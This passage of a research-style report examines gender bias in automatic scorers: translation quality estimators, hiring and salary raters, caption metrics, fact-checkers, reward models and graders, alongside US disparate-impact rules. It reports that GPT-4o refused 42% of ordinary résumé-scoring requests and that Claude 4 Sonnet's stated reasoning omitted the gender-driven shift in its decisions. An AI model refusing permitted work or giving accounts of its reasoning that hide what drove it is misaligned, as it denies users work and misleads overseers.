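| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.997 | 74.0% |

CometKiwi 22 has almost the same ratio in German and Hindi. In German it nearly always identifies the correct gender, while in Hindi it does little better than chance. Someone choosing a Hindi scorer by the ratio alone would prefer CometKiwi 22 to CometKiwi 23 XL, which is right far more often.

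Zaranis and colleagues plot each scorer's error rate against its distance from parity and look for scorers that no other scorer beats on both. They advise against using prompted language models for work where gender matters, and name MetricX 23 XL and CometKiwi 23 XXL as better options. But the scorer with the lowest error rate always passes this test, however strong its preference on ambiguous sources. CometKiwi 23 XXL made the fewest errors of the eleven scorers but had the strongest masculine preference in its family. Users still have to decide how much bias to accept for greater accuracy.

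Evaluations should also report accuracy separately for each gender. Zaranis and colleagues tested CometKiwi 22 on sources where the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender. They found that adding a machine translation of that preceding sentence cut the overall error rate from 28% to 19%. The rate fell from 32% to 10% on masculine sources but rose from 25% to 28% on feminine ones.

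## How small differences in score affect selection

People usually turn scores into decisions by keeping every item that reaches a threshold or by ranking the items and taking the best. Premise 5, that equal scores lead to equal treatment, concerns this step, which can also turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in treatment.

Suppose a scorer always gives the feminine version of a translation 0.999 times the masculine version's score, such as 0.7992 and 0.8000. That F/M ratio matches MetricX 24 XL's average in German, one of the closest to 1 that Jang and colleagues measured. A translation system that generates both versions and keeps the higher-scoring one will still pick the masculine every time. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.0008 has the same effect as a gap of 0.08.

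This extreme result requires candidates that differ only in gender. If they also differ in wording, the wording can outweigh a small preference. Suppose differences in wording shift the gap between two candidates' scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The masculine candidate then wins about 53% of the time when the ratio is 0.999, and about 95% of the time when it is 0.98.

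### Thresholds

When items are selected by a score threshold, the effect of a small difference in score depends on how many items score close to the threshold. Let S(t) be the share of masculine versions that score at least the threshold t. If every feminine version scores r times its masculine counterpart, a feminine version passes only when its counterpart scores at least t/r, so the share of feminine versions that pass is S(t/r).

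For a threshold of 0.80 and a ratio of 0.98, t/r is 0.816. A feminine version therefore passes only if its masculine counterpart scores at least 0.816, so when the masculine counterpart scores between 0.80 and 0.816, only the masculine version passes. The next table assumes that masculine scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the F/M ratio is 0.98 for every pair.

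| Threshold | Masculine versions kept | Feminine versions kept | Difference | Feminine rate ÷ masculine rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.0% | 96.6% | 2 points | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 74.8% | 54.9% | 20 points | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 15.9% | 5.7% | 10 points | 0.36 |
| 0.88 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2 points | 0.21 |

The same scorer looks almost fair at a threshold of 0.75 and very unfair at 0.88. The percentage-point difference between the two selection rates is largest when the threshold is near the middle of the scores, where most items lie. But the ratio of the two rates keeps falling as the threshold rises, so the most selective users see the greatest relative disparity.

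The spread of the scores matters too. With a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.03, a threshold of 0.80 would keep 58% of the masculine versions and 51% of the feminine ones, a much smaller difference. If every masculine version scored between 0.7 and 0.9, even a ratio of 0.90 would not affect selection at a threshold of 0.5, because all the feminine versions would pass too.

An average ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee equal selection. Suppose every masculine version scores 0.80, while half the feminine versions score 0.78 and half score 0.82. The average ratio is 1, but a threshold of 0.79 selects all the masculine versions and half the feminine ones, while a threshold of 0.81 selects half the feminine versions and none of the masculine ones. The two versions in every pair fall on the same side of any threshold only when their scores are equal.

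### Filtering translations

Zaranis and colleagues counted how many Italian translations of the gender-ambiguous sentences in MT-GenEval would pass a threshold of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL, which they describe as typical for filtering training data. The threshold keeps 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

Both sets contain translations of the same 1,100 sentences, so the gap of 12 percentage points is about 130 sentences. In at least that many pairs, the masculine version passes and the feminine version fails. The number could be higher, because any pairs with the opposite result would shrink the gap.

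If a developer filtered a collection of masculine and feminine translations at these rates, the feminine share would fall from 50% to about 46%, or from 30% to about 26%. A translation system that used the filtered collection would be trained on fewer feminine forms, although Zaranis and colleagues did not train one to measure the effect.

The example covers one language, one threshold and the CometKiwi scorer with the strongest masculine preference, so other filters may have smaller effects. Real collections also contain many sentences that state the person's gender. For those, the own-source ratio, which compares two correct translations, is more relevant, because a filter checks each translation against the threshold, not against an incorrect translation. CometKiwi 23 XXL's own-source ratio in Italian was 0.991, which could still lead a filter to exclude some feminine translations.

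### Choosing among 50 candidates

Zaranis and colleagues also tested ranking. They used the translation model TowerInstruct to translate the ambiguous MT-GenEval sentences into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Portuguese. As a baseline, the model produced one translation per sentence by greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely next word at each step. For comparison, it produced 50 varied candidates per sentence, and either CometKiwi 22 or CometKiwi 23 XXL picked the best.

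The gender measure counts matches with words that appear in only one of the two human reference translations, such as *bibliotecaria* or *bibliotecario*, and subtracts the masculine matches from the feminine ones. The quality measure is COMET-22, a scorer that compares a translation with a human reference.

| Method | Quality against feminine references | Quality against masculine references | Feminine minus masculine matches |
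|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

The paper calls the last column a difference in the number of matches, but the values are probably percentage points. Averages of whole numbers over six languages would be multiples of one sixth, and two of the three values aren't. If every translation matched exactly one reference, −45.67 would mean that about 73% of translations were masculine and 27% feminine.

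Reranking with CometKiwi 22 made the translations slightly more masculine, and reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL made them slightly less so. Zaranis and colleagues, who treat CometKiwi 22 as the biased scorer, conclude that a biased scorer makes the disparity worse and a fairer one reduces it.

That description conflicts with the paper's own F/M ratios for ambiguous sentences, which show the stronger masculine preference in CometKiwi 23 XXL. Going by those ratios, reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL should have produced the more masculine translations. It does have the better error-rate ratio on sources that state the gender within the sentence, but the reranking experiment used ambiguous sources.

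Chance may explain part of the mismatch, since the paper reports no significance test for these figures. If reranking changed the gender in one translation out of ten, the standard error of the change over 6,600 translations would be roughly 0.8 percentage points, or more because the six languages share the same sentences. The increase of 1.17 points with CometKiwi 22 could then easily be noise. The decrease of 2.20 points with CometKiwi 23 XXL would be harder to explain by chance.

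The ratio is also likely to be a poor predictor of reranking, because a ranking depends on how large the gender gap is relative to the other differences between candidates. Suppose one scorer adds 0.01 for a masculine form and 0.005 for better wording, while another adds 0.03 and 0.05. With a base score of 0.80, their F/M ratios are 0.988 and 0.964. If a well-worded feminine candidate competes with a clumsy masculine one, the masculine candidate scores higher under the first scorer, 0.810 to 0.805. The feminine candidate scores higher under the second, 0.85 to 0.83, even though that scorer's ratio is further from 1. CometKiwi 23 XXL may resemble the second scorer, but testing this would require the scores of all 50 candidates.

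Greedy decoding is also a misleading baseline for measuring a scorer's effect. Suppose a translation model gives the masculine form a 65% chance in every sentence. Greedy decoding always chooses the more likely form, so the difference in matches is −100. Picking one of the varied candidates at random would give −30. A scorer that raised the masculine share from 65% to 80% would give −60, which looks fairer than greedy decoding even though the scorer increased the bias. Zaranis and colleagues don't report a random pick from the 50 candidates, so we can't tell from the table whether either scorer increased or reduced the masculine bias. Comparing the two scorers with each other avoids this problem.

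With the matching method, a candidate that uses a synonym or neutral wording may match neither reference. A value closer to zero could therefore mean fewer masculine words rather than more feminine ones.

The F/M ratio shows which version is selected when two candidates are otherwise equal. It doesn't show how often candidates are this close, so a developer who wants to know how a scorer affects a translation system has to measure the system's output.

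### The four-fifths guideline

US employment law compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom an employer selects. The best-known standard is the four-fifths guideline, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted for hiring tests and similar procedures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978).

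The filtering result from Zaranis and colleagues would pass the guideline. The filter keeps 63% of the feminine translations and 75% of the masculine ones, a ratio of 0.84, which is above 0.8. The guideline applies to job applicants, not translations, but the calculation shows how much disparity such a cut-off allows. The result also depends on whether the tester counts translations kept or discarded. The filter discards 37% of the feminine translations and 25% of the masculine ones, so it rejects feminine translations almost one and a half times as often.

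Under the guideline, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the disparity is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers. The gap of 12 points on 1,100 sentences is about six standard errors, so it would easily meet the statistical condition, but its practical significance has to be judged separately.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. US courts generally don't use it as the legal test for disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

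They also show that the result depends on selectivity. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the cut-off. If another employer hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and passes, although the difference is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. The ratio for the invented scorer in the threshold table also falls as the threshold rises.

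An employer can choose a threshold where the ratio looks acceptable. Raghavan and Kim warn that the scores may still rank one group well below another, and that these rankings can influence later stages of hiring. They also describe developers who test a model, remove the inputs that contribute to a disparity and rebuild it until it passes. This may reduce discrimination, or it may only protect the company from lawsuits.

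Under the federal guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to decide who passes may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by their scores.

### New York City's rule for scores

Calculating a selection rate requires decisions, but many hiring programs produce only scores. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers such programs, requiring employers and employment agencies that use automated employment decision tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias.

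The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains how to calculate the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that scores applicants, a group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and the ratio is that rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

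The impact ratio can therefore be very different from the ratio of scores. Suppose 100 men all score 0.8000 and 100 women all score 0.7992. The median is 0.7996, so selecting everyone above the median selects all the men and none of the women. The women's average score is 0.999 of the men's, but their impact ratio is 0. In the less extreme example from the threshold table, with equal numbers of each version and an F/M ratio of 0.98, about 61% of the masculine versions and 39% of the feminine ones would score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.64.

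Using the median prevents an auditor from choosing a threshold that makes the scorer look fair, but it may not match how employers use the scores. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, and the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews the top 20 applicants will interview no women.

The law also sets no pass mark for audits. According to the DCWP, the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action based on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

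### The federal guideline's legal status

The four-fifths guideline may soon disappear from the EEOC's rules. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines that contain it unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The office argued that the guidelines pressure employers to make decisions based on race, because they base liability on unequal effects regardless of intent. It noted that the guidelines were still in effect.

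Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still face liability for disparate impact. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes an employment lawyer who says private plaintiffs can still bring such claims.

Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on it. In July, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that month that the EEOC expected to rescind parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The EEOC later sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

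Rescission would not repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 or New York City's law, which has its own definition of the impact ratio.

### Why group ratios are not counterfactual

The four-fifths guideline and the impact ratio compare the people who actually applied, as demographic parity does. They don't measure what would have happened to one applicant if her gender had been different. The women and men in the sample may differ in experience, qualifications or the jobs they applied for, and these differences affect the ratio.

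A group ratio can be low even if the decision-maker treats matched applicants alike. In the 1973 Berkeley admissions data, women's overall admission rate was 0.78 times men's, just below four fifths. Yet men's and women's rates did not differ significantly within most departments.

Selection rates can also be equal when a scorer penalizes women. Suppose a résumé scorer deducts 5 points for a woman's name, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Half the men deserve 72 points and half deserve 60. Half the women deserve 78 and half deserve 60, but they receive 73 and 55. The employer interviews half of each group, so the selection-rate ratio is 1. Giving the women men's names would raise their scores to 78 and 60, so the average F/M score ratio is about 0.93. A woman who deserved 72 would score 67 and miss the interview, while a man with the same résumé would get one.

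Under the EEOC's guideline, a large difference in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if a special recruiting programme has made the female applicants unrepresentative of those who normally apply. A swap test doesn't have this problem because both versions describe the same applicant.

The Justice Department's opinion also draws on this distinction. It reads Title VII's ban on discrimination "because of" sex or race as referring to but-for causation, meaning the employer would have decided differently without that characteristic. A swap test checks for this kind of causation, at least for the signs of gender in an application. A group ratio can prompt an investigation but can't establish but-for causation by itself.

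The 0.84 from the Italian translations is calculated like a legal ratio, but it compares gendered versions of the same sentences, so differences between the sentences can't explain it. Testers can do the same with other scorers by applying the threshold people use in practice to both versions of each pair, then reporting the two selection rates and the share of pairs in which only one version passes. In the example with feminine scores of 0.78 and 0.82, a threshold of 0.79 gives different decisions for half the pairs, even though the average F/M ratio is 1.

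## Swap tests on scorers of people, comments and answers

Outside translation, swap tests find gaps in both directions. Recent language models tend to rate an applicant higher under a woman's name, but several models estimate a lower salary for her. The gaps in other types of scorer have no consistent direction. The tests differ in what they change and in whether the two versions clearly deserve the same score.

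### Early tests of employers and sentiment scorers

Economists ran swap tests on employers before anyone ran them on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the study of names mentioned earlier, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, equal treatment would have produced roughly equal callback rates.

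Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés because an employer might notice the same résumé under two names. With a program, a tester can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the two results directly. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts their design this way, using names that indicate gender instead of race.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) applied the method to sentiment scorers, which estimate how strongly a text expresses an emotion. Their Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 English sentences built from templates, such as "This woman feels angry" and "This man feels angry". They ran 219 scorers from a competition on these sentences and compared the average scores for the two genders. Several scorers gave significantly higher scores to one gender, though the gaps were mostly small. The two example sentences should get equal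 scores because they describe the same anger in the same words.

*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) reports that Radaideh and colleagues (2025) found that language models assigned more negative sentiment to texts with male names or pronouns.

### Ratings of résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, changed only the applicant's first name. They took 60 anonymised American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five language models then scored each résumé in whole numbers from 1 to 10 under 12 female and 12 male Japanese first names, each paired with the surname Sato.

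Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.121 to 0.203. The average score was around 6, so the F/M ratio was about 1.03. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It was too small to be significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

Each résumé was considered for two jobs, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse, and female names had an advantage for all four jobs. Occupational stereotypes don't explain this result, because a scorer that followed them would have favoured men as finance managers.

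The preference also remained when the models were explicitly told to disregard the applicant's name and gender. The gap fell only to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily removed the gap, because it made the two versions identical. The models still gave these identical prompts different scores 17% of the time, so part of the variation between individual pairs is unrelated to gender. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

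Larger audits in English also found a preference for women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a study by An and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model gave women higher scores across about 361,000 résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite Rozado (2026), who found that nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions. One proposed explanation is that developers trained the models to avoid discriminating against women and overcorrected. None of these audits tested this explanation by comparing a model before and after that training.

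### Realistic hiring prompts

Simple audits may understate the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed names and pronouns to indicate race and gender, then compared interview rates. Every prompt included an instruction against bias.

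Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points when they gave four open-weight models a short prompt. When they added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared across the models and prompts they tried. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured women over men or Black applicants over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps, but in one test Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for women.

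The preference for women remained about as strong when Karvonen and Marks removed the company's statements about diversity, which they had suspected might be responsible. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and found no mention of either. The reasoning described an applicant's military experience as a strength in one version of the résumé and as a drawback in the other.

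The realistic prompts may have exposed an existing preference. In the simple setting, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left few decisions close enough to the cut-off to change. With realistic details, Mistral Small 24B accepted only 40%. A constant advantage for women affects more decisions when more applicants are near the cut-off, as the filtering of translations showed. Comparing a model's probability of "yes" in each version would help show whether the preference grew or the standard became stricter.

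The most effective correction changed the models' internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in each model's activity that best separated male from female applicants, then moved every résumé to the point halfway between the two groups. Gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The correction could also change how many people got an interview. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, which an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to take into account.

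Comparing only a male and a female name can miss the effect of having a name at all, because the F/M ratio stays at 1 if a name changes both scores by the same number of points. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, while a version of Claude rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either.

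### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked five language models for a salary instead of a rating, and the salaries favoured men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 public résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness.

The male versions had a higher average salary for every model in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, or F/M ratios from 0.990 to 0.973.

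However, the swap changed more than the name. The female version of one résumé described an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might pay a technical lead more for reasons unrelated to gender. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined each identity with each description. The table shows how much the estimated salary rose when only one of them changed from female to male:

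| Model | Recruiter: name, honorific and pronouns | Recruiter: description | Senior expert: name, honorific and pronouns | Senior expert: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | −0.19% | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% | +2.85% |

All eight effects of the description were significant. The effect of the name, honorific and pronouns was significant for three models acting as recruiters, but only for Llama acting as a senior expert. A tester who reported only the combined gap would attribute to gender a difference that came largely from the adjectives and job descriptions. Whether the swap should include those words depends on the causal question. If gender leads people to describe equally skilled workers differently, a full counterfactual would change the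 descriptions too.

The right salary also depends on whether an employer uses the number as a recommended offer or as a forecast of what the person will earn. Two people with the same record should get the same offer, but a lower forecast for a woman could be accurate, because women still earn less than comparable men. Kusner and colleagues' argument about loans applies here, since an accurate forecast can reproduce the unfairness in the outcome it predicts. An employer who based an offer on such a forecast would extend the pay gap to the new employee.

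The salary results are compatible with the audits that found higher ratings for women, because the same applicant could be more likely to get an interview and still receive a lower offer. But the studies differed in their models, résumés and languages as well as in the type of question, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the reversal. Asking the same models for both a rating and a salary, with only the name changed, would test this directly.

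### Metrics for captions

Text-generation metrics score a program's output by comparing it with reference text written by people. In an early test, *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Gao and Wan, 2022) changed the gendered words in image captions about men to make female versions, using only images whose reference captions contained no gendered words. If the reference mentions a person in a red shirt, "a man in a red shirt" and "a woman in a red shirt" match it equally well, even if the image shows a man, because the metric doesn't receive the image.

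The table gives results for five metrics on 203 captions. The ratios are the average female score divided by the average male score.

| Metric | Average male score | Average female score | F/M ratio | Male version higher | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.433 | 0.404 | 0.933 | 97% | 0% |
| MoverScore | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.997 | 83% | 0% |
| BARTScore | −3.458 | −3.564 | 1.031 | 85% | 0% |
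| METEOR | 0.166 | 0.151 | 0.910 | 45% | 45% |
| BLEU | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |

BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, almost always scored the male caption higher. MoverScore also scored the male caption higher in most pairs, although its ratio is nearly 1. BARTScore usually scored the male caption higher too, but its ratio is above 1 because its scores are negative.

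BLEU gave the two captions in each pair equal scores because it counts the words and phrases that a caption shares with the references, and a neutral reference contains neither "man" nor "woman". But this also means that BLEU gives neither word credit for agreeing with "person".

### Verdicts on statements and conflicts

Equal treatment is usually easy to justify in fact-checking, because the truth of a claim about history or public spending doesn't depend on the speaker's gender. Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested six language models on 8,243 short statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They kept each statement the same, varied the speaker's job title (such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman"), and had the models label the statement true or false.

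When the speaker's title was switched between male and female, the models changed their verdicts on 6.5% to 23.6% of statements. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B each labelled statements false more often when the speaker was a man, by 2.3 percentage points. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B did so more often when the speaker was a woman, by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference.

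A small difference in overall rates can hide many changed verdicts. Llama-3.2 3B had the highest flip rate, 23.6%, but its share of false verdicts was only 2.2 points higher for men. About 12.9% of statements went from false to true when the title changed from male to female, and about 10.7% went the other way. Some of these changes probably reflect general instability. The models used their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and the flip rates include any changes that would occur from repeating the same prompt.

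Equal treatment is clearly right in some cases, but in others the swap itself causes problems. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected the claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge", but accepted it from a "Male Judge". Nothing about the judge could justify the difference. The model accepted another statement, "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", only from a female US representative. The truth of that statement depends on who is speaking, so a clue to the speaker's identity could be relevant. The swap also turned a third speaker into a "Former Female President", although no woman has been president of the United States.

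GPT-4.1 Mini gave fairly similar verdicts to the male and female versions, but for 7.4% of statements it gave the neutral version a different verdict from both. A male–female comparison would miss this effect of using a gendered title.

Swapping genders is harder in moral conflicts because they involve two people. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses posts in which someone asks whether they are in the wrong, and makes four versions of each, one for each combination of genders. One post is by a man whose boyfriend leaves used contact lenses around their home. Changing only the boyfriend's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one. With all four versions, a tester can check whether the partner's gender has the same effect when the writer is a man as when the writer is a woman.

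### Reward models

A reward model's gender preference can influence a chatbot trained with it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "she" or "he" for a technician or a customer. The sentences don't otherwise reveal the person's gender, so neither version deserves a higher score.

The models examined most closely differed in which version they scored higher. Skywork-8B scored the "she" version higher in only 27% of pairs, ArmoRM-8B in 51% and Eurus-RM-7B in 65%. In a wider group of 16 reward models, six significantly favoured men, four favoured women and six showed no clear preference.

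These results depended on the test. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork-8B's figure from 27% to 39%. ArmoRM-8B looked neutral on pronouns but scored the gender-stereotypical sentence above the anti-stereotypical one in about two thirds of the sentence pairs described earlier. Eurus-RM-7B scored "they" above "she" in 83% of pairs and above "he" in 86%, a much stronger preference than it showed between women and men.

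Demir and colleagues changed the gender in the prompt rather than in the answer. They scored answers without gendered words under two prompts, one about a man and one about a woman. Their reward model gave the identical answer a higher score under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons. This alone doesn't show bias, because a reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. But the male advantage was larger for answers that a chatbot had written for the male prompt. A constant would shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so it can't explain that difference.

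Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train a chatbot. They first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on conversations without references to people, and at that stage it treated groups similarly. Standard training then made its answers more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. Methods that penalised those differences slowed the increase but did not prevent it.

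Image reward models score how well a picture fits a prompt, such as "A photo of a nurse". This prompt doesn't specify gender, so a picture of a male nurse fits it as well as a picture of a female nurse. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares scores for sets of images that vary the person's gender. The score gaps between genders are among the largest for nurses, receptionists and handymen.

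### Grades for students

In automated grading, a swap test and a comparison of real students measure different things. In a swap test, a tester could submit the same answer twice, once with Anna's name at the top and once with Adam's. The answer would deserve the same grade both times, so any consistent difference would be evidence of bias. But many grading programs receive only the answer. If it doesn't refer to the student's gender, the swap changes nothing and the ratio of scores is automatically 1.

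Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023), in *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, compared real students instead. They trained two language models, BERT and GPT-3.5, to grade answers to six tasks, using more than 6,000 human-graded answers. They trained separate versions on answers from male students, female students and both. One of their measures was the mean score gap, the difference between male and female students' average grades.

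The models trained on both genders produced smaller mean score gaps between the two groups than the human graders did, while those trained on one gender produced larger gaps. Swapping the names on the answers would not have measured this effect of the training data's composition.

Like a ratio of selection rates, a mean score gap combines differences between the students with differences in how the program grades them. Suppose girls deserve an average of 3.2 points and boys deserve 3.0. A program that gives both groups an average of 3.1 has no mean score gap, but it underrates the girls by 0.1 and overrates the boys by 0.1. If the program's gap is smaller than the gap in human grades, that is an improvement only if the human gap was partly mistaken. Latif and colleagues also compared error rates by gender, which addresses this problem as long as the human grades are reliable.

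A swap test can miss indirect effects of gender, such as the effect of Anna's career gap. If girls tend to write longer explanations than boys who understand the topic equally well, a program that deducts points for length will give girls lower grades whatever name is on the answer. Comparing the grades of girls and boys whom experts judge to have the same understanding would reveal this.

### When gender changes the right answer

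Before training for equal treatment, Demir and colleagues worked out how often it was appropriate. They assembled 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and a language model sorted the pairs into three classes under a policy the researchers had developed with experts. About 67% called for equivalent answers, as with cooking instructions. Another 15% required different answers, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 18%, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either was acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute the policy's assumptions.

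In many medical cases, giving a man and a woman the same score would be a mistake. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care, changes a patient's gender and name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medical history. It leaves out 22 cases that involve pregnancy or sex-specific organs, where the swap would make no sense. Some of the remaining cases may still deserve different scores. Abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could come from an undiagnosed ectopic pregnancy, so a doctor might reasonably treat her case as more urgent than a man's.

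A résumé presents the opposite difficulty, since equal scores can leave an earlier disadvantage in place.

### Why results don't carry over

A scorer's result on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another, even when the tasks look similar. ArmoRM-8B passed a test with pronouns but did badly on one with stereotypes. The models Karvonen and Marks tested treated applicants almost equally until the prompt named a company. One training method that Demir and colleagues tried did well on tests with fixed answer choices, but the free-form answers it produced still differed between groups much more than those from their best method.

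The reasons for a preference probably differ too. A caption metric may favour "man" because of patterns in its training text. A chatbot's training against discrimination may affect its answers when the prompt is clearly about hiring, while its salary suggestions may reflect what it has learned about actual wages. These explanations are untested, but they would account for a preference for men in one task and for women in another.

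The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable either. Keita and colleagues found salary gaps of between $756 and $2,715 a year, and a 3% lower offer means the same thing in dollars or yen. The 3% advantage for female names on the Japanese résumés would change if the scale didn't start at 1. A fact-checker gives only a verdict, so a slight preference either leaves the verdict on a statement unchanged or reverses it.
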